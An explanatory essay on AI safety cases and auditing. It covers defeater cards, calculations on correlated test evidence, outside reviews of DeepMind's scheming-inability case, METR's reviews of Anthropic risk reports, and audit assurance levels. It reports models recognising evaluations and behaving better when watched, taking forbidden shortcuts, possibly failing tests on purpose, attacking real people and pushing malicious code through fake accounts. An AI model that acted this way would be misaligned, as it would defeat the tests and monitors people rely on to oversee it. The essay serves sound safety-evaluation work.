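The card also has a version, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. It has no field for the person who accepts the remaining risk. To protect privacy, Gohar and colleagues want the card to record reviewers' professional backgrounds without identifying them. That may be reasonable for reviewers, but a firm using the card should add a named owner for the remaining risk.

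The researchers tried the cards on two systems, a small drone and a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more cards from seven systems. They wrote these cards themselves and left user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the cards help other teams find more faults.

The drone card shows both the value and the limits of the form. The original safety argument assumed that combining several sensors makes the drone better at detecting other aircraft. According to the card, badly calibrated sensors can make the same error together, so combining them can make detection worse. The doubt also covers radar clutter and partly hidden obstacles, but the proposed remedy only keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Every field on the card is filled in, yet the remedy leaves most of the problem unsolved. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which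 a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones.

### Models that recognise tests

Some doubts affect many pieces of evidence at once. The most important one for current AI models is that they may recognise tests and behave better in them than in real use.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, presents findings from tests of new models. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

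The model could consider that it was being tested and then carry on as usual, so the 96% figure does not show that its behaviour changed in 96% of runs. If it wonders about tests just as often in ordinary work, such as summarising a real contract, its suspicion does not help it distinguish tests from real work.

Other evidence suggests that the suspicion does affect behaviour. Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts from its automated behaviour audits, using tools for reading the model's internal states. The investigator linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness of a test made the behaviour better or worse,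 or by how much. The complaint is fair, because a reader needs the size and direction of the effect to correct the test results.

A small experiment shows one way to measure how a model's behaviour changes when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one test, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Because such runs are expensive, peralice tried only one change to the instructions, but a large developer could probably afford to repeat the comparison across many tests.

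AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training and better recognition of tests could each explain the improvement, but only better training would make the models safer.

A model's belief that it is being tested does little to excuse a bad result. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a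 test as important evidence even when the model thinks the test is a simulation. An evidence pack should therefore not dismiss a failure just because the model wrote "this is probably a test".

### Why ten tests can be worth little more than one

If a model recognises one test, it will probably recognise others of the same style. Ten passes may then add much less than ten times the support of one, as a small calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

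Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model behaves well in real use. A well-behaved model passes every test. A badly behaved one has a 20% chance of being able to recognise this style of test, in which case it passes every test. Otherwise, it has a 50% chance of passing each test.

A badly behaved model therefore passes the first test with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Multiplying the reviewer's even odds by this ratio gives 5 to 3, so one pass raises their confidence from 50% to 62.5%.

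If the reviewer treats ten passes as independent, they multiply by 1.67 ten times, which gives a combined ratio of about 165 and raises their confidence to 99.4%. But a model that recognises the first test also recognises the other nine, so a badly behaved model passes all ten with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.201. The correct ratio is therefore about 5, and the correct confidence is 83%. A hundred more tests of the same style would not noticeably raise the confidence, because the 20% chance of recognition remains.

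Barrett and colleagues give a general formula for what a second item of evidence, E₂, adds to the first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The vertical bar means "given". New evidence adds most to confidence in the claim when it would be unlikely given the earlier evidence alone, but likely if the claim were also true. By the tenth test in the example, a pass is nearly certain whether the model is good or bad, so it adds only about 0.05 percentage points.

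The reviewer would learn more from evidence with different weaknesses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use alongside fixed tests. For the document agent, people could read emails from ordinary work, when the agent has less reason to suspect a test.

### Ways to state confidence

A claim can contain a probability, which is separate from confidence in the claim. For example, a reviewer might be 90% confident that an agent discloses client information in fewer than 1 in 200 emails, but would probably be less confident that it never does. A report that gives only one percentage should make clear whether it is the probability in the claim or the confidence in the claim.

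Verbal grades of confidence are the easiest to read. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. It supports this with four smaller claims that use only the weaker grades "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can justify a stronger conclusion, but not if they would all fail together. One of the four is the company's alignment assessment, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

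Verbal grades also make changes hard to interpret. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying it was less certain because of recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It was right to say so, but a reader cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

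Likelihood ratios are one of a family of confirmation measures, which show how much a piece of evidence changed someone's confidence. The simplest, called the Eells measure, is the confidence after seeing the evidence minus the confidence before. If a reviewer in the example above had started at 95%, one passed test would bring them to about 97%. The test would have added less than two points, so the 97% figure alone would make its support look stronger than it was.

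A Bayesian network extends this reasoning to a whole case. The analyst draws the uncertain statements as points, joins them with arrows to show which affect which, and gives each point a table of probabilities. Software works out how new evidence changes the other probabilities. The ten-test example is a small network in which two points, "behaves well in use" and "can recognise these tests", both have arrows to every test result. The network can therefore represent a shared weakness if the analyst includes it. The tables also grow quickly, since a statement that depends on seven yes-or-no statements needs probabilities for 128 combinations.

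Subjective logic separates a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, describe an opinion about a claim with three main numbers: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

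b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With four pieces for and four against, belief and disbelief are both 0.4 and uncertainty is 0.2. An ordinary probability could be 50% in both cases, but a manager should order some tests in the first case and find out why the results conflict in the second.

The method has different rules for combining independent and dependent evidence. Suppose ten sources each have eight favourable results and no unfavourable ones, so each has a belief of 0.8. If the analyst treats them as independent, the combined belief is 80/82, or about 0.98. If the analyst treats them as dependent and averages them, it stays at 0.8. Herd and colleagues also give each step of the argument its own opinion. A doubt about whether the system recognises tests fits naturally in the opinion on the step from good behaviour in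 tests to good behaviour in use, because it weakens that step even though the test results may be accurate.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Developers can use numbers to compare doubts and decide which to work on first. Numbers can also show that a case is much weaker than it looks. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a case about cyberattacks in which seven parts all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. If a reviewer were 95% confident in each part, which most people would consider good, multiplying those figures would give only 70% for the fragment.

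A whole case has many more parts, so this is a serious problem for anyone who wants high confidence that a catastrophe will not happen. The problem is less severe where a claim has several separate lines of support, because the claim can still hold if one of them fails. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method could provide the confidence needed for the worst harms.

The main objection is that the inputs are often guesses. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the guesses more consistent by asking 50 simulated experts, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in different roles, how likely various doubts were to prove justified. The answers ranged from 19% for models scheming their way past extra training to 73% for attackers having data that the evaluation missed. Over ten repetitions, they typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the method is repeatable,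 but not that its estimates are right, because copies of one model share its blind spots.

In a well-known 2017 critique, the safety researchers Graydon and Holloway showed that proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments could give implausible results. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system was ready for use. Gohar and colleagues cite them for the further worry that people can manipulate such measures to create an illusion of rigour.

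Later methods address parts of this criticism. Assurance 2.0 checks the logic separately from the probabilities, so high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a broken step. Herd and colleagues require the analyst to state how strong each step is and whether the evidence is independent. Neither change provides the validation that Graydon and Holloway wanted. Herd and colleagues illustrate their method on a simple example, and Barrett and colleagues applied theirs to the seven-part fragment. Validating a method would require showing that systems whose cases score high turn out to be safer.

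The ten-test example gives some support to both sides. Its answer of 83% depends almost entirely on the invented 20% chance that a bad model can recognise the tests. If that chance were 5%, the answer would be about 95%, and if it were 40%, the answer would be about 71%. Reporting "83%" alone would be false precision. But the calculation also shows that the firm should stop running similar tests and find out how well the model recognises them, which the grade "likely" would not have shown. It seems best to calculate the numbers, publish the range and the inputs that matter most, and avoid making approval depend on a single figure.

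### Does the person deciding understand the case?

A carefully calculated figure is of little use to a decision-maker who doesn't know what could make it wrong. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but this is less true now that AI can produce a coherent case that nobody has thought through. In their later work on the fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues therefore propose assessing the decision-maker's understanding.

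The method uses two documents. The "Understanding Basis" explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision, including which simplifications the case makes and why they are close enough to the truth. In the "Personal Understanding Statement", the decision-maker claims to understand four things: the system in its setting, the safety argument, the decision itself, and why they framed it that way. For each, they must show they can explain it, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it, and revise their view when something changes. They also list what they do not understand and whether it matters.

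An assessor could ask the managing partner what would happen to the document agent's case if a contractor joined an internal mailing list. A partner who understands the argument would see that it no longer holds, while one who had read only the conclusion might answer that the agent is still 95% safe.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind but have not tried them on real decision-makers. A chief executive could prepare for the questions without learning much, and an employee may be reluctant to give a failing grade to the person who pays them. The list of what the decision-maker does not understand may be the easiest part to adopt, since it takes little time and gives an outside reviewer something specific to ask about.

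## Two outside reviews and what they found

Outsiders have published detailed reviews of safety arguments from two frontier developers. Six people examined a case from Google DeepMind, working almost entirely from public documents. An organisation that evaluates AI models examined three of Anthropic's arguments and saw unpublished material from the company.

### DeepMind's argument

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's leading models at the time. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked the necessary abilities. This meant they did not have to show that the model had no hidden aims, which would have been harder.

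*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out the premises:

1. Human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and AI systems will be under oversight at least as strong. A misaligned model would therefore need the stealth of a highly skilled human.
2. The model would also need basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them.
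3. DeepMind's stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires, and Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse on them than people do. It therefore lacks the necessary stealth.
4. A model that fails DeepMind's situational awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fails them.

If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, DeepMind only has to show that the model lacks one of them. This gives the argument a backup, because the situational awareness results could still support the conclusion if the stealth tasks turned out to be flawed. But the reviewers think either ability might be enough by itself. For example, somebody could give the model the background information it would otherwise have to work out. DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacks both abilities, and neither set of results could make up for flaws in the other.

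### How the review worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, which adds up to roughly four person-months. Their expertise covered safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, but some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

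They worked in this order:

1. They studied safety cases and the Assurance 2.0 method.
2. Each of them read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down their doubts.
3. They examined its scope and purpose, and checked the structure and logic of the argument.
4. They built a model of the system as DeepMind might use it.
5. They brainstormed ways in which a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, and developed four of them in detail.
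6. They weighed the test evidence, checked the cited literature and looked for counter-examples.
7. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

Many of the final findings already appeared as doubts in the team's combined notes from the first reading. Members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of them. The reviewers say that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before going further. A developer that cannot wait three months could probably learn a lot from a few experienced readers in a week.

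### What DeepMind left undefined

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind used the case to decide on a deployment or published it only as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, so their findings are harsher than a research paper would deserve. They also say the gaps reflect the state of the field. Still, a company that cites a safety case in a model card should expect people to read it as a reason to trust the model.

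DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", and in another paper the company said society should set the threshold. As a working definition, the reviewers counted as severe any single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind is right that a company should not decide alone how much harm society will accept, but it could have chosen a provisional figure. Without one, nobody can say whether a particular accident would disprove the claim.

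The paper also did not describe the system, so readers could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also the tools, memory and permissions that a working agent would have. The reviewers wrote their own description with eleven components, including the people who assign and review the work. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model.

The setting was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Use across Google could cause much more harm, because its staff maintain products that billions of people use.

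DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable sign that it had expired. The reviewers point out that situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so the company would be working to add some of the abilities that the case depends on the model lacking.

### Can ordinary employees cause severe harm?

The first premise assumes that ordinary oversight prevents people from causing severe harm. DeepMind labelled its support for this assumption as threat modelling and examples. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over the company.

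They then looked for counter-examples and found two clear ones. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a harmful change to a powerful system got past ordinary controls without unusual stealth.

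Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so by their definition only CrowdStrike contradicts DeepMind's premise. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its premise concerns deliberate sabotage. But controls that miss an honest mistake may also miss sabotage. To defend the premise, DeepMind would need evidence of how reliably ordinary controls stop harmful changes, both accidental and deliberate.

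The second premise also has weaker support than DeepMind suggested. DeepMind described it as expert consensus and cited two sources. Both treat situational awareness as important for deliberate deception, but neither establishes how much of it a model would need. One also discusses ways AI systems can go wrong without situational awareness, which DeepMind did not mention.

### How far the tests supported the claim

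The reviewers graded the test evidence on a five-point scale, from strong confirmation of a claim to disconfirmation.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| Current models do not reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate |
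| They lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The safety case needs the claims about deployment, which are the ones with weak support.

Two of the five stealth tasks provided most of the useful evidence. One tested whether the model could hide the traces of an action, and the other tested whether it could get prohibited text past a classifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on both. Its poor result on a long strategy task is less informative, since bad planning could explain it just as well as a lack of stealth could. In another task, models tried to influence people's decisions without detection and succeeded 35% to 56% of the time. The reviewers count this as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim.

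In nine of the eleven situational awareness tasks, the model had to notice that it could not finish a job without changing a configuration file. Because these tasks are so similar, the reviewers treat the suite as about three distinct tests. A model could also fail all nine because it is bad at using tools or gives up easily, even if it understands its situation well.

Two members of the team tried to weigh the evidence with confirmation measures such as likelihood ratios. They found this valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but judged the outputs "not directly useful". They left point estimates out of the main text because the inputs were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. This result is notable because the paper's co-authors include Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop Assurance 2.0 and has written about using confirmation measures in it.

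### Three counter-cases

The first counter-case is that the tests cannot support a claim of inability. A model might fail on purpose, which DeepMind acknowledged but did not rule out. The reviewers add that safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of about one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that nobody can show this by testing a system from the outside. This objection applies to almost every current safety case for a frontier model, including DeepMind's. Kaur's calculations about rare harms also support it.

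The second counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind described it only in the abstract, without saying who reviews the model's work, who can stop it, or how quickly. DeepMind's comparison with human employees is also doubtful, because AI systems can produce more work, and faster, than people can realistically review.

Third, DeepMind offered evidence about the product but almost none about the process or organisation behind it. A test of one version is weak evidence about the next unless the developer controls what changes between them. Readers would also want to know how DeepMind protects its tests from tampering and who can veto a deployment. DeepMind probably has procedures for much of this, so some of these gaps may be in the published case rather than in the company's practice.

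DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, and the reviewers report no comments from the company on their draft. A short reply could have settled whether the case was meant to support a deployment.

### METR's grades

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of three reviews of Anthropic's reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do and what risks they pose. METR assesses each major claim in three ways:

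- Adequacy of information: did the developer explain its evidence clearly, or could it easily resolve an ambiguity by sharing more?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and does the developer admit how uncertain it is?
- Agreement: does METR think that evidence from the report or elsewhere strongly supports the claim?

It also grades each problem it finds by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but the key conclusion still holds. A critical issue probably affects the key conclusion.

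Grading the reasoning separately from the conclusion is useful because a developer can argue badly for something true. But the severity grades depend on whether METR still accepts the conclusion, which it may do because of evidence the developer never presented. METR can therefore find no critical issues in a very weak report, as happened in May 2026.

### The first two reviews of Anthropic

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument appears in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Anthropic described as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from its alignment assessments.

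The reviewers also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability. They then asked for more detail on five points, and Anthropic changed one of its answers. It had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model whose reasoning is under pressure may learn to make that reasoning look harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

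METR wanted to compare the checklist answers with the beliefs of employees who had not seen those answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was not substantially different. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had since fixed its report. METR agreed that the risk was low.

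METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers had more than two dozen questions this time, and some of the answers did not reassure them. Anthropic told them privately that its published test of whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

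METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. The model might recognise the tests, and outside testers had seen misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of this review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor issues from a second version of the review. METR published both versions, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the first, which covers the original report. That is sensible, because the second version alone would not show how much Anthropic had needed to fix.

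### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review, from May 2026, covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes two main steps in the argument: that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, and that AI research served as an early proxy for other dangerous fields.

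Anthropic's models scored so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the results could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Three thought the model could likely become such a replacement, and two thought this was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify what they had meant. Anthropic later explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

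However, one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a no, but told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different".

| Answer | At first | After the follow-up | As Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% (the lowest option) | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Likely | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

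METR (2026) graded the miscount as a significant issue in the original version of its review. The reviewers had noticed part of the problem in March, when they read in Anthropic's published system card that five people had changed their answers. At the time, they called the "0 of 16" result somewhat overstated and graded this as a minor issue. They learned about the missing answer only through private correspondence.

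Contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk was also a problem. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, but nobody went back to them, so the follow-up was far more likely to lower the count than to raise it. METR saw summaries of the messages and had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. It rated the follow-up as a minor issue.

The lowest answer option weakened the argument more than the miscount did. It read "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as those who put it at zero. If all 16 had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Even a correct count of 16 out of 16 would therefore not have shown that the risk was very low. METR suggests adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write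 in any percentage.

The wording may also have influenced people. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its introduction explained that the answers would help rule that level in or out. The table containing the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considers the wording and the small sample minor problems. It is more worried that people may be bad at judging how AI affects their work, and says its own randomised trials with software developers have given it reason to suspect this.

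The argument would still have had gaps even with better answers. Anthropic gave no explicit reason to expect AI research to become automatable before, say, dangerous work in biology. METR thinks this is probably true but wants to see an argument for it. AI could also speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people choose the overall direction.

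### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

The grades from the updated version of the May review show how a weak argument can end in agreement.

| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
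| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the original report. Its own evaluations suggested that the model was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's private material helped but was not enough on its own. If the reviewers had relied only on the original report, they would probably have disagreed with its conclusion. They would also have asked for much more information, and called some of the issues critical if Anthropic could not provide it.

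Much of this outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Months without a disaster are a good reason to worry less about a model already in use, but they could not have justified releasing it. A reader who sees only that METR agreed could easily miss this difference.

The review took just over seven weeks. Anthropic shared its unpublished supporting document on 6 March 2026 and received a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. On 27 April, METR sent two versions of the review. One assessed the risk report as it stood, and the other took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make, including a corrected description of the survey. As in March, METR recommends the original.

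METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. It could remove sensitive information or veto the whole review, but did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. For this review, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if it never appeared.

Not all later reports have had the same scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader approach that the evaluators have also tried, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside four companies.

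### What the reviewers had to rebuild or request

DeepMind's reviewers mostly had to reconstruct what was missing, while Anthropic's could ask for it.

| What the reviewers needed | DeepMind's case | Anthropic's reports |
|---|---|---|
| The harm in question | No threshold for "severe harm", so the reviewers set one | A definition of sabotage risk, but too little detail on the abilities that sabotage would take |
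| The system and its setting | No full description, so the reviewers built one | Some details of training and use, which Anthropic supplied privately |
| The routes to harm | Three informal scenarios, which the reviewers supplemented with their own | Eight or nine listed routes in the sabotage reports, with reasons to think each one unlikely |
| The methods behind the evidence | Published tests, but no evidence that the model had tried its best | A summary of the survey, with the questions and follow-up details available only on request |
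| The weakest points | A list of doubts, with no explanation of why DeepMind accepted them | No clear statement in the first report of which evidence mattered most |

Private access helped most with facts about how Anthropic had produced its evidence. Reviewers could not have learned from the public report that one of the 16 employees had never answered the question. But anyone reading that report could see that AI research might speed up dramatically before AI fully automates it. DeepMind's reviewers needed only the published argument and some knowledge of past accidents to challenge its first premise. A developer that refuses to share private records can therefore still learn a lot by publishing its argument in full.

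Reviewers who have to reconstruct missing material spend time on it and may get it wrong. DeepMind could answer some of the criticism by saying its real system differs from the one its reviewers imagined. Anthropic can't answer the criticism of its survey that way, because METR had the actual questions.

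## Access and independence: how far to rely on a reviewer's verdict

METR could ask Anthropic for its survey questions, while DeepMind's reviewers had to work from what the company had published. Readers need to know about such differences before they rely on a verdict, because a finding of no serious problems is weak reassurance if the reviewer had no way to detect them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Some of its many co-authors work for METR and other organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from more auditing. But the paper openly states how little current audits can establish.

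### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor assumes | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
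| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, unredacted safety cases, staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, the training data and internal messages about safety | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company hid no training run above an agreed size |
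| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | Nobody has a method of cheating that the system's designers failed to foresee | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even if it tried to evade them |

An AAL-1 audit can catch dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and reads its decision records. This can expose a company that reported only its best results, but the auditor could still miss a system the company hid.

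An accurate audit can also mislead people who apply it too widely. For example, an auditor may correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled, but the company's own staff may use a version with broader permissions. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", and an AAL-1 audit can rule out only a few such errors.

The paper puts current practice no higher than AAL-1, the lowest level. As of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and assessments were one-off and mostly about models rather than the organisations behind them. The paper counts METR's unusually detailed 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

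Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The main advantage of AAL-2 is that auditors no longer rely chiefly on what the company tells them. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large under California's SB 53, so cost is a weak reason to stop at AAL-1.

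AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. To rule out a secret training run, auditors would have to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, which is technically hard. AAL-4 would also need tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure and tests for tampered chips. The paper suggests that if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but it describes both dates as uncertain.

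Some work since then has gone beyond AAL-1 in some respects. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. The assessment resembled AAL-2 in its length and use of interviews, but METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, and it examined the pace of research rather than whether Anthropic follows its safety procedures.

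### What each kind of access can settle

| Access | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises | Whether the premises are true |
| Model queries | That the model can do something, once it has done it | That the model cannot do something, since it may have failed on purpose or for want of a better prompt |
| Model internals | Whether the audited model matches the deployed one | Whether the model fails on purpose, though internals can provide evidence |
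| Training records | How the developer trained the model, as far as the records go | Training that never entered the records |
| Staff interviews | Whether employees know a procedure, and where their accounts conflict | Whether an account that nobody contradicts is accurate |

Queries are more informative if the auditor can switch off the safeguards. If a model behind a filter doesn't help with a cyberattack, the auditor can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the filter blocked the answer. Testing it without the filter better shows what could happen if somebody got past the safeguards.

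Documents are of limited use without people to explain them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, claims that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He exaggerates, but METR learned about the missing answer in Anthropic's employee survey by corresponding with the company, and might never have found it from documents alone.

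### Redaction and controlled viewing

A reviewer can check redactions by reading the full version next to the public one, asking why each passage was cut, and considering whether the conclusion would look different with it restored. In 2025, METR compared the full and public versions of Anthropic's sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

The reviewer should also tell the public what kind of material is missing. After METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

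The 11-week assessment at Anthropic gave readers much less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It could also publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

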